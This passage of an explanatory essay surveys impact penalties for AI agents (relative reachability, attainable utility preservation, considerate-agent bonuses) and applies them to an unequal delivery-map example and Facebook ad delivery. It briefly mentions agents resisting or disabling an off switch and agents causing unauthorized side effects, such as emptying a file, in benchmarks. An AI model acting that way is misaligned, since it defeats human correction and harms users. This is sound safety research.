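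Krakovna and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the ordinary inaction baseline was the better choice, with extra reward for keeping the task complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) disagreed in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objecting that such a reward could encourage an agent to resist being switched off. They called offsetting an unsolved problem and pointed out that inaction is not always safe, since a car whose software does nothing on a highway will probably crash.

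In all these versions, the baseline is a reference point, not a standard for how well things should go. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this distinction when it contrasts the side-effects literature with research that uses a baseline to evaluate performance. The consequence, as Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020, is that any bad outcomes in the default course of events "don't count as side effects of the agent's actions," because the agent did not cause them.

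### Three measures of deviation

An early measure considered only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state, so it did not penalize further damage once return was impossible. For example, if a robot in a room with two vases breaks one, it can no longer return to the baseline and receives the maximum penalty. Breaking the other vase adds nothing to that penalty, so the robot has no reason to avoid it.

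**Relative reachability**, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; b) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x from s and 0 if it can't. With both vases intact, the robot can reach all 16 states. After it breaks one, it can reach only 8, so the penalty is 8/16, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only 4, and the penalty rises to 12/16, or 0.75. A discounted version also counts the extra time needed to reach a state, so it penalizes changes that the agent could reverse with some effort.

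**Attainable utility preservation**, or AUP, considers goals instead of states. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the reward for the real task, λ is the weight, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a. Suppose the robot has three auxiliary goals worth 10 points each: putting flowers in the first vase, putting flowers in the second, and standing by the window. Breaking the first vase makes one goal unattainable, so the fraction is 10/30. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, the robot loses about 0.22 points, more than the 0.1 it would gain from a shortcut.

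The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized as much for gains in ability as for losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects someone to switch it off can gain ability by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But the agent is also penalized for useful improvements.

**Future tasks**, the method from 2020, replaces the penalty with a bonus for staying able to do whatever the agent might be asked to do next. In a world without randomness, the bonus is

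β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, mᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that the next task will be to reach state i, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The agent would need nᵢ steps to complete that task from its current state, and mᵢ steps from the baseline state. D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. Ignoring travel time, the robot's bonus halves when it breaks one vase and halves again when it breaks the other. A task that was impossible in the baseline adds nothing to the bonus, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi. Without randomness, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, but it gives a clearer reason for caring about side effects, which is that someone may want to use the room again.

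### What the penalties achieved

The first experiments used gridworlds, which are simulated floors of a few dozen squares. In one, a box blocks the agent's path, and an agent that takes the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty took a slightly longer route and left the box in the open. Agents with the older measure pushed it into the corner, as did agents without any penalty. Across all their test worlds in 2018, Krakovna and colleagues got the best results from relative reachability and AUP with the stepwise baseline, and from undiscounted relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline. For each test, they used the value of β that gave the best results on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to expect couldn't choose β that way.

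Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds, which tested for problems such as offsetting, interference and disabling an off switch. Only the full version of AUP passed all five tests. Its auxiliary goals were random, and in one test as few as five were enough. This supports the method's premise that an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns of cells. Its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns, and any changes the agent causes to them count as side effects. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

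| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Building, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These results are encouraging but uneven. A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP in the last two tasks but also reduced the agent's reward more. When the researchers raised the weight on AUP far enough, the agent stopped moving.

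The future-tasks method avoided both interference and side effects in every gridworld small enough for exact calculation. In a puzzle with three boxes, the researchers had to estimate the method's bonus with a neural network. The agent then caused about one side effect per game, compared with three without the bonus.

Lindner and colleagues warn that when small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, as they can in real environments, almost anything an agent does will register as a huge impact. The agent does nothing if the designer gives the penalty a high weight, but a low weight allows real damage. They also argue that the measures still depend on someone to specify which effects are good, bad or neutral.

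### Penalties for language-model agents

Much of the recent work on side effects in language-model agents measures the problem without changing the agent's reward. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, counts any change the user did not authorize as collateral damage. Eleven models caused such damage in 15.2 percent of runs, with rates from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The damage was most common when the request was ambiguous and the model guessed instead of asking.

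*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks with a hidden check for one particular harm. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding them twice. The agent prevents duplicates by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of the tasks, but only 37 percent without the harm. The researchers built the benchmark from tasks that had already led another model to cause the harm, so the second figure does not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

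Neither benchmark would probably detect an unequal delivery map. A firm that asks an agent to choose five districts has authorized it to choose any five. A hidden check could compare racial groups, but someone would have to think of it and supply the data.

This work also retains the older emphasis on irreversible change. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions POLAR, a guard that blocks an agent's actions if they are hard to reverse. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the idea to reading, using test environments where just looking at something can permanently remove an option the agent needs.

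Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, carry AUP itself over to language models. A language model has no convenient table of future rewards, so they replace the auxiliary goals with scores from other models, which act as overseers. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action.

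The method also adjusts λ automatically to meet a target rate of violations that the user sets. In tests on text adventure games with a target of 10 percent, each recorded violation raised λ by 0.09 and each step without one lowered it by 0.01, so the increases and decreases balance when one step in ten is a violation.

The games offer chances to lie, steal and betray people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, including one that served as a "Fairness Monitor," scored its options. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5 percent without the penalty and 10.9 percent when the penalty had a target of 10 percent, while average reward fell from 54 to 49. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate was 12.7 percent and reward did not fall.

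Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a suitable baseline can be hard to find. In the games, they used whichever available action had the fewest ethical violations. They could identify that action because the games come with a list of violations, and they had a model count the violations for each action. Few businesses have anything comparable for their decisions.

### An unequal launch in the ten-district city

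None of these papers tests its penalty on a delivery service. The analysis below extends their formulas to the ten-district city, where the planning software can choose only five districts and picks those with the most expected orders. It assumes every district takes equally long to open or close. Other ways of modeling the city could give somewhat different results.

With an inaction baseline, the software compares each map with a city where the firm never launched the service. None of the 252 ways to choose five districts out of ten takes fast delivery away from anyone, because nobody had it before. A penalty that counts only losses is therefore zero for every map, and one that counts all changes is the same for every map, since each map changes service in exactly five districts. Subtracting the same amount from every option leaves their order unchanged, so the software still chooses districts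 one to five, and the racial gap is still 53 percentage points.

(A launch can take something away indirectly. If a grocery store near the sixth district closes because its customers in the fifth now order online, residents of the sixth are worse off than if the firm had done nothing. The penalty would register this only if the software modeled the store and looked far enough ahead.)

A penalty on all changes can even widen the gap. Suppose the firm has room to serve six districts. Without a penalty, the software serves districts one to six, which reaches 41 percent of Black residents and 70 percent of white residents. Now suppose the penalty for each district served equals the value of 198 orders. The software still serves the fifth district, which has 200 expected orders, but drops the sixth, which has 196 and is 90 percent Black. The gap grows from 29 percentage points to 53. An agent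 that tries to reduce its total impact gives up the actions that earn it the least first, and here that means dropping a district where most residents are Black.

Measures based on reversibility have the same problem. The firm can redraw its map next month, so the launch doesn't put any other map out of reach, and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is zero. The discounted version counts the time it takes to switch maps. But every map with five districts is equally far, on average, from all the other possible maps, so the penalty is again the same for all of them.

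The firm cannot undo the time that residents spent without the service. As fast delivery raises orders in the fifth district, replacing that district with the sixth costs the firm more each year. The swap is still possible, so a reachability measure would show no loss.

Another difficulty with AUP is that it measures only the agent's own abilities, because every Qᵢ describes what the agent itself could achieve. Yet in *Deducing Impact*, a short illustrated post, Turner (2019) writes that "impact is in the eye of the beholder" and gives the example of a traffic jam, which matters a great deal to late commuters and hardly at all to anyone else. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues say they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent." In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) criticize this family of methods for considering only how an agent's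 actions affect "its own future abilities", and propose counting the welfare of others instead.

In the ten-district city, a resident of the sixth district who has no car may find it hard to get groceries home, but that doesn't affect what the planning software can do. Random auxiliary goals would, on average, give every five-district map the same penalty. A designer could add an auxiliary goal about deliveries to the sixth district, but the launch would hardly change the software's ability to achieve it, because the software could redraw the map later. The designer would also have to know in advance who is likely to lose out, and AUP was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

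The way a designer describes the world to the agent can also hide the problem. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an early impact penalty, advise against overly detailed descriptions because they can make the agent react to irrelevant changes. Lindner and colleagues discuss this advice using the example of online sales, where an agent that forecasts demand would do better to use broad aggregates than to model each customer. That is sensible for forecasting, but if the aggregate is the number of people with fast delivery, every map of five districts scores 5,000, regardless of who those people are.

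The method of Overman and Bayati is the most promising of these for the delivery map, because an overseer can score anything, including the gap between groups. Suppose a fairness monitor gives the map of districts one to five a score of 3 out of 10, and gives 8 to the map that replaces the fifth district with the sixth. The first map brings in 1,100 orders and the second 1,096. The outcome depends on the baseline:

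- **The more equal map.** The order-maximizing map pays a penalty of 5λ, so the software switches to the more equal one once λ exceeds 0.8.
- **No launch at all.** If the monitor gives this a 10, because nobody is ahead of anyone else, the penalties are 7λ and 2λ. The software again switches once λ exceeds 0.8. Above 548, it launches nothing.
- **The order-maximizing map.** The more equal map now pays the penalty of 5λ, because the formula treats a better score as just another deviation. The software never switches, however large λ becomes.

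A firm that treats its existing business plan as the cautious default would be in the third situation. It could avoid the problem by counting only scores that are worse than the baseline, but that version would also allow the order-maximizing map.

Even with a good baseline, the monitor needs data on race and some standard of fairness, and the planning software has neither. The automatic adjustment works only if somebody records an unequal map as a violation. Otherwise, λ falls a little at every step, and the software becomes steadily less cautious about that harm.

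### Withdrawing a service people already have

An impact penalty could be more useful when a company takes a service away. Suppose the firm already serves districts one to six, and costs rise until a district needs 199 orders to pay for itself. Closing the sixth district would save the firm the equivalent of 3 orders, and 1,000 people would lose the service. If the baseline is that existing routes keep running, the closure counts as a change caused by the software. A penalty worth more than 3 orders for each district closed would keep the sixth district open. It would need no data on race, and most of the people it protected in this city would be Black.

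The measure has to record what residents have, just as the cruder penalty in SafeLife recorded every cell. Undiscounted relative reachability would not penalize the closure either, because the firm could reopen the district later.

In 2022, Amazon stopped sending its own trucks to two Washington ZIP codes. An impact penalty that used continued service as its baseline would have counted this withdrawal, but it could not have determined how much weight drivers' safety deserved.

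The protection fails when some district has to lose its service. If the firm loses one district's worth of vans, every possible closure carries the same penalty, so the software closes the sixth district because it has the fewest orders. The racial gap grows from 29 to 53 points, as it did when the penalty applied to the launch.

A penalty on withdrawal also protects the existing customers of an unequal service. Suppose the firm launched in districts one to five, and the forecast for the sixth later rises to 205 orders while the fifth stays at 200. The software would swap the two districts and shrink the racial gap, unless the penalty for closing a district is worth more than 5 orders. Whether the penalty helps Black residents therefore depends on who had the service when the software began measuring changes. Adding new districts, as Amazon did in Boston, avoids this conflict, but only if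 the firm will pay for more capacity.

### What the penalties were meant to prevent

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that the penalties were never meant to decide who should benefit from a service. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues treat agent design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, observe what the agent does, and correct their mistakes. The danger is that the agent will do something irreversible before they can correct it, such as injuring a worker or breaking expensive equipment. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue other goals keeps correction possible, even if the designers don't yet know the right goal. Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), similarly asks in the post series *Reframing Impact* how to "avert catastrophic incentives." Krakovna and colleagues said in 2018 that their approach was not a complete solution to side effects.

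By that standard, a penalty of zero for an unequal launch is not a malfunction. Amazon's 2016 map could be corrected, and within a week of Bloomberg's story the company agreed to serve Roxbury. It would also be odd to expect a formula that uses no information about human values to settle a question of fairness on which people disagree even when they know all the facts.

The reply is convincing as an account of what the methods are for. It is a weaker reason to leave other side effects for later, because repeated correction works only if the designer notices the mistake and wants to fix it. Amazon, for example, changed its map only after outsiders pressed it to.

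Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classify side effects by properties such as severity, reversibility and whether the agent can observe them. An unequal delivery map is reversible and far from catastrophic, and software without data on race cannot observe it. Saisubramanian et al. note that discussions of risk have often focused on catastrophes, although companies usually test for those before releasing a system. They write that milder side effects with significant consequences are more frequent and often overlooked, especially when the only remedy is to withdraw and rebuild the product.

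## Penalties that count the people affected

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add other people's prospects to an agent's reward, rather than measuring only the agent's own abilities. Their method can favor a more equal delivery map, but only if the designer decides which people to treat as a group and how much weight to give that group's losses.

### Caring coefficients

In their model, an agent finishes its task, and then other people use the same place. A value function V gives the total reward that one of these people can expect, starting from the state s′ in which the agent leaves things. The agent may not know what the others want, so it considers several possible value functions and gives each a probability P(V). It earns its ordinary reward r₁ as it works, and its last step also brings a bonus:

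final reward = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

Here γ is a discount factor, and F measures how well the others can expect to do. The researchers call the weights α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. An agent with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else. The table shows four versions of F.

| Version | F(s′) | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s′) | The average prospects of everyone affected |
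| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) that has any chance of being right | People in the worst situation the agent thinks possible |
| No negative change | Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | What people had in the starting state s₀ |
| Worst-off agent | The lowest αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′) of any person i | The person with the poorest expected prospects |

The expected-value version rewards the agent for helping people as well as for not harming them, while the no-negative-change version does not reward improvements. The last version replaces α₂ with a separate coefficient αᵢ for each person.

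The worst-case and worst-off versions differ in how they handle uncertainty. Suppose one neighbor has a 99 percent chance of a value of 8 and a 1 percent chance of −50, because of a possible allergy, while another is certain of 5. The worst-case version depends only on the −50. With equal coefficients, the worst-off version averages the first neighbor's prospects to about 7.4, so it depends on the second neighbor's 5 instead.

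In one experiment, six agents had the goal of playing with a doll, and each entered a simulated room at a different point. The agent that played first chose where to leave the doll. With the expected-value bonus, it left the doll near most of the others, and with the worst-case bonus, it minimized the longest walk to the doll. With the no-negative-change bonus, it left the doll in its original place, because moving it would have put it farther from one agent. An agent that considered only its own future needs left the doll by its own door, and one with no bonus took the doll away.

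### What consideration cost in the experiments

An agent that plans for its own future use of a room can still harm someone with different needs. In a simulated kitchen, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their expected-value agent with one that planned as if it would be the next cook. The second agent was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step. It also wiped up after preparing peanuts but did not disinfect the kitchen, so a cook with a peanut allergy could not use the room. The expected-value agent took one more step than the other to disinfect the kitchen, and the next cook could work normally.

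In another test, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with only one key. The first agent could leave with the key, return it afterwards, or let the second agent go first. Each step carried a one-point penalty, and the second agent received a far larger penalty if it failed to make a box.

| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
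|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key afterwards | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Waits and goes second | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. By waiting, the first agent loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8, so it waits only when it values the second agent's points more than its own. In a related test, an even higher weight made the first agent carry heavy materials for the second, even though it lost more than the second agent gained.

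An agent that considers the average effect on others can still leave a minority out. In a simulated mail room, the agent had to choose where to leave a key that five others might need. When α₂ was 1, it chose the nearest room, which only two of them could enter. When α₂ was 5, it chose a room open to four. It walked to the common area, which all five could reach, only when α₂ was 25.

Caring about one person can also burden another. In a test with a garden, an agent that gave a small weight to the owner's interests walked around the flowers. When that weight was ten times larger, the agent gave up 50 points to put up a fence, which forced a third agent to take the long way as well.

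These worlds are tiny, and the researchers gave the agent either the others' value functions or a short list of possible ones. The agent also receives the bonus only when it finishes, so it may have a reason never to finish if it expects the bonus to be negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in the expected-value version if every step lowers the agent's reward, there is no discounting, and finishing is always possible.

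### Whom to count in the ten-district city

The experiments did not involve delivery, but the formulas extend easily to the ten-district city. Suppose every resident gains equally from fast delivery. An expected-value bonus then depends only on the number of people served, which is 5,000 for every map of five districts, so the software still chooses districts one to five. The no-negative-change bonus is also the same for every map, since nobody had the service before launch.

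The expected-value version can distinguish between maps if people's needs differ. If fast delivery saves each resident of the fifth district one hour a month and each resident of the sixth three hours, replacing the fifth with the sixth saves 2,000 more hours and loses 4 orders. The software makes the swap if an hour saved counts for more than 0.002 orders. This approach needs no data on race, but it does need data showing that the sixth district has few shops and few cars.

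Protecting the worst-off person does not help by itself, because every map leaves 5,000 people without the service and the worst-off resident is always one of them. Counting each district as one person does not help either, because five districts always go without the service.

The formula works if the designer counts each racial group as one person and measures its prospects by the share of its members who have the service. The software then maximizes

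orders + a · (percentage of the worse-served group with fast delivery)

where a is the number of orders the firm would give up for one percentage point.

| Districts served | Orders | Coverage of the worse-served group | Best when a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1,100 | 14.7% (Black residents) | Below 0.17 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 1,096 | 38.2% (Black residents) | 0.17 to 15.8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 | 1,006 | 43.9% (white residents) | Above 15.8 |

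Swapping the fifth district for the sixth gains 23.5 points and loses 4 orders, or 0.17 orders per point. Also swapping the fourth for the ninth gains only 5.7 more points, because white residents become the worse-served group, and loses another 90 orders, or 15.8 per point. No weight would make the software serve all three mostly Black districts, because white coverage would then fall to 31.8 percent.

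The near-tie makes the range between 0.17 and 15.8 so wide that a designer could choose the weight a carelessly and still get the one-district swap. If the sixth district's forecast were 150 orders instead of 196, the swap would need a weight above 2.1.

Adding the two groups' percentages, instead of using the lower one, would be a mistake. There are fewer Black residents, so each of them changes the sum more than a white resident does. The software would make the first swap at a weight of 0.35 and the second at 7.9. Above 9.6, it would serve all three mostly Black districts and create a 53-point gap in the opposite direction.

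Measuring the worse-served group's coverage also has an advantage over penalizing the gap between groups. A firm can shrink the gap without improving anyone's coverage, either by taking the service away from the better-served group or by launching nothing.

### Who sets the weight, and for which groups

The weight a sets how much the firm will give up for more equal coverage. The formula gives the firm no reason to set it above zero, and a firm that preferred a larger gap could make it negative. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same coefficients to harm people deliberately. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, which makes suitable weights hard to find. Coverage avoids some of that difficulty because it is measured as a percentage for both groups, but a percentage point may be worth more to people who live far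 from a shop.

Researchers studying how AI systems should serve people with conflicting values face the same choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites formal results showing that no single objective can satisfy everyone at once. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a rule for combining people's views also needs social conditions that make it legitimate, and proposes structured deliberation and audits. On this view, whether to set the weight at 0.17 is as much a question for a city council or regulator as for an engineer. But a public body can set the weight only if it knows that the term exists and what must be given up for each point, and Amazon did not even publish where its members were.

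The designer also has to choose the groups. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes methods that balance several people's interests, but these methods start from an identified set of stakeholders and a utility function for each. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), the original researchers (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues) suggest giving subgroups their own coefficients, with higher weights for those who expect less, or letting each subgroup's members vote on what it values. They report no new experiments on these ideas.

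Each grouping can hide other inequalities. The one-district swap raises Black coverage to 38 percent but leaves districts nine and ten with no coverage. If most of the city's residents over 75 lived there, a term for race would not measure their exclusion. Adding a term for age would help them, but only if the designer thought to include it. Voting within a group has a similar weakness, because a majority in the sixth district could outvote the people in the ninth.

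### Taking turns

A firm that cannot serve everyone at once could serve them in turn. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) show in *Remembering to Be Fair* why the timing matters. Suppose two countries each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. If one gets its whole share in the first two months, the totals are equal at the end, but the other country has gone two months without protection. An auditor who checks only at the end will miss this difference, which monthly checks would reveal.

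A system that takes turns must keep track of who has gone without. The researchers tested this in a simulation where a bank lent to two groups with different credit scores. The bank lost points for any difference between the numbers of loans the groups had received, and many more if it missed a 10 percent profit target. Every version met the target, and the one trained with the researchers' new method had the smallest differences. But the score compares numbers of loans, so equal numbers would count as fair even if one group were twice as large.

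*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that some conflicts between people's interests can be resolved only over time, as in a queue. In the ten-district city, the fifth and sixth districts could alternate years. Using a long memory takes a lot of computation, so *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older decisions less weight. The system then needs only a limited memory, but a neighborhood's claim weakens as its exclusion gets older.

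### Learning what people need

The agent could guess other people's interests from its own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, trained a simulated robot that shared a room with a cat, where either could injure the other in a collision. The robot estimated how good it would be, by its own standards, to be in the cat's position, and combined this with its own prospects. Robots with a lower selfishness setting injured the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time, partly because injuring the cat removed the only danger in the room.

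This works for harms that both parties would dislike, such as collisions. It would fail in the kitchen with the salt, where the tall agent wrongly assumed that the next cook was like itself. A planner designed by people with cars might make the same mistake about the sixth district.

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) call obtaining the value functions an important challenge and suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. But people can choose only among the options they have, so this method could repeat the mistake of judging the sixth district's demand by orders placed when delivery was slow.

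The same researchers extended the bonus to cover what people believe. In one experiment, a robot took a longer route to avoid knocking over a wet-floor sign, because a person who did not see the sign would slip. Two other robots, one without the bonus and one that assumed people could see everything, knocked it over. Amazon's exclusion of two Washington ZIP codes had a similar effect, if the attorney general was right that members did not know why their parcels were late.

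In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measure how much a person's actions affect what happens next, which doesn't require knowing the person's goals. In their simulations, an assistant learned to move boxes to increase one user's influence, while a bystander also had places to reach. They compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of randomly generated worlds, depending on the conditions. A more capable assistant did not always do more damage, and in the same world, the result depended heavily on the assistant's objective.

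In the ten-district city, a random reference would reveal more than the inaction baseline. Each district has the service in half of the 252 possible maps, so Black coverage averages 50 percent. Under the order-maximizing map it is 14.7 percent, although nobody loses a service they already had. But if the designer adds up everyone's influence, gains elsewhere cancel the loss, so the designer must again choose whom to count.

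### When the provider misjudges the benefit

Even a company that wants to do good can harm people if it has the wrong idea of what benefits them. Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, describe this with three quantities:

- U is the value the provider gets from a system.
- B is the system's true benefit to society.
- B̂ is the provider's estimate of B.

Their idealized provider first discards every option that another option beats on U or B̂ without doing worse on the other. It then picks the remaining option with the highest B̂. The externality is

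ΔB = B(the provider's choice) − B(the choice it would make if it knew B)

and it is harmful when ΔB is negative.

In the ten-district city, let U be orders and let the firm estimate the benefit by the number of people served. Every map serves 5,000 people, so the firm chooses the map with the most orders. If the true benefit is the coverage of the worse-served group, that map scores 14.7%. A firm that knew this would choose the third map in the table and score 43.9%, so the externality is −29.2 percentage points. Such a firm would be much more generous than most companies, since the third map brings in 94 fewer orders. A firm willing to lose only 4 orders could still remove most of the harm by making the one-district swap.

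Kulynych and colleagues argue that research on fair algorithms often misses such harms because it examines a system's inputs and outputs but not the world around it. A home-rental site could treat all its guests equally and still drive up rents for neighbors who never use it. A police department could allocate patrols with equal error rates across areas, but residents of minority neighborhoods might still face more danger from each encounter.

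Even with better information, the provider may be unable to afford the fairer option, or may profit from harms that fall on other people. Some goals are also harmful even when a system treats every group equally. Facial recognition surveillance that works equally well on every skin color still takes away everyone's privacy. The coverage term for the ten-district city has the same problem, because it counts being served as good. It would give a high score to a predatory lender that reached both groups equally.

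### Pushing back from outside

If the provider can't or won't act, the people affected may be able to change what the system does. Kulynych and colleagues call tools for this protective optimization technologies, or POTs. A POT searches for changes to the system's inputs that take little money or effort and will leave those people better off after the system has adjusted. People already do this informally. *Stirring the POTs*, by Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa, describes Uber drivers who switched off their apps together to trigger higher fares. Rural players of the game Pokémon Go added false footpaths to an online map so that more creatures would appear nearby.

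The navigation app Waze sent drivers through Leonia, a New Jersey town near a bridge to New York, when the highway was slow. Leonia briefly closed its streets to outsiders, but a court ruled the closure illegal. Kulynych and colleagues calculated which streets the town could slow down instead, for example with speed bumps or lower speed limits, so that the shortcut would no longer save time. They minimized the total length of street that would have to change.

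Waze would start routing cars through the town once highway traffic slowed to an estimated 31 miles per hour or so. If the town could make trips along individual streets take up to 25 percent longer, the highway would have to slow to 26 miles per hour first, and with a 75 percent limit, to 19. In Lieusaint, a French town with the same problem, the 75 percent limit would lower the threshold from 16 miles per hour to under 10. Residents' own trips would also become longer, especially in Lieusaint. These figures are calculations from map data, and no town tested them. The diverted cars would probably go through another town, and speed bumps would not keep cars out of the original town if highway traffic stopped completely.

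Kulynych and colleagues also used 1,000 German loan records to simulate a bank. The bank's model wrongly refused some applicants who had little money in their accounts but would have repaid. Simulated volunteers took out and repaid a few carefully chosen loans, and the bank retrained its model with these loans added to its data. Ten such loans reduced the wrongful refusals by nine, or by seven when other new loans also entered the data. Refusals of other applicants did not change on average.

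However, the bank also approved more people who would default, and this error rose sharply from the seventh loan onward. Those borrowers could have debts they can't pay and worse credit scores. The volunteers would also need access to the bank's data, or similar data, and enough money to borrow and repay.

### Objections to outside pressure

Gürses and colleagues list earlier complaints that privacy tools which feed false information to a system are dishonest, pollute databases, waste resources and let their users free-ride on others. They reply that such input is a kind of feedback, and that the systems themselves often free-ride on public roads and on people who never use them. This reply fits some cases better than others. A speed bump deceives nobody, and the volunteers do repay their loans, but a false footpath misleads everyone who uses the map.

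Another objection is that the people with the most resources may win. In the ten-district city, the sixth district could take the fifth's place with five extra orders, and the fifth could win it back with two extra orders of its own. The contest would favor whichever district could spend more. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge this danger and conclude that designers should build such tools for people with less power. Amazon's 2016 offer to expand wherever more neighbors joined Prime gave people a legitimate way to apply such pressure, but they had to pay for a membership without its main new benefit and hope that enough others would do the same.

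Providers can also respond by filtering out the new inputs or banning the people behind them. Kulynych and colleagues argue that this would at least expose the provider's priorities. They concede that users may be unable to influence a system this way if it tracks them through many channels, because they control too few of its inputs.

Gürses and colleagues defend POTs partly by arguing that companies have responded so poorly to the harms they cause that POTs may often be the only protection people have. Roxbury is a counterexample, because publicity and political pressure were enough there. But in Leonia, residents had their local government's support and it still could not keep the streets closed.

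## Facebook's ad delivery and the attempt to correct it

Public pressure eventually changed Facebook's optimizer, whereas in Boston it had changed the map that Amazon's planning produced. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed with the US government to limit how much the people who see a housing ad can differ by race and sex from the people the advertiser targeted. The agreement applied a constraint on group outcomes, like those sketched for the ten-district city, to a very large commercial system. Outside researchers have since tested the constraint.

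### How the auction chooses an audience

Whenever a user scrolls to a spot where an ad can appear, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for an action such as a click. The estimated action rate is a machine learning model's prediction of how likely a given user is to take that action. Ad quality depends partly on how often people hide the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and the platform bids on their behalf.

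Suppose that an employer bids $2 per click, that the quality of its ad is worth 1 cent, and that the best rival ad has a total value of 5 cents. If the model predicts that men will click 3 percent of the time, the employer's ad has a total value of 7 cents for men and wins. If it predicts 1 percent for women, the total is 3 cents and the ad loses. With equal numbers of men and women in the audience, women would make a quarter of the clicks if everyone saw the ad. But no woman sees it, because the auction shows each person only the ad with the highest total value.

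A gap can also arise if the model predicts 3 percent for everyone. If other advertisers compete harder for women, the best rival ad might be worth 8 cents for a woman and 5 cents for a man, and the employer again reaches only men. The auction can therefore produce a gap by at least two of the four routes, correlated inputs and unequal costs.

### Identical targeting, different audiences

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues looked for both effects by buying ads as ordinary customers. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads and did not target any of them at a particular race or sex.

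Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. To estimate race, the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded a list of white voters from one set of media regions and nearly as many Black voters from another. They could then estimate the breakdown by race from Facebook's breakdown by region. About 10 percent of the ads went to people outside those regions, so their race remained unknown.

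In an earlier study, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker advertised careers in science and technology on Facebook. According to Ali and colleagues, more men than women saw the ads, although Facebook had more female users and women were more likely to click. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women were more expensive to reach because of their higher click rates, so a modest bid lost more auctions for women than for men.

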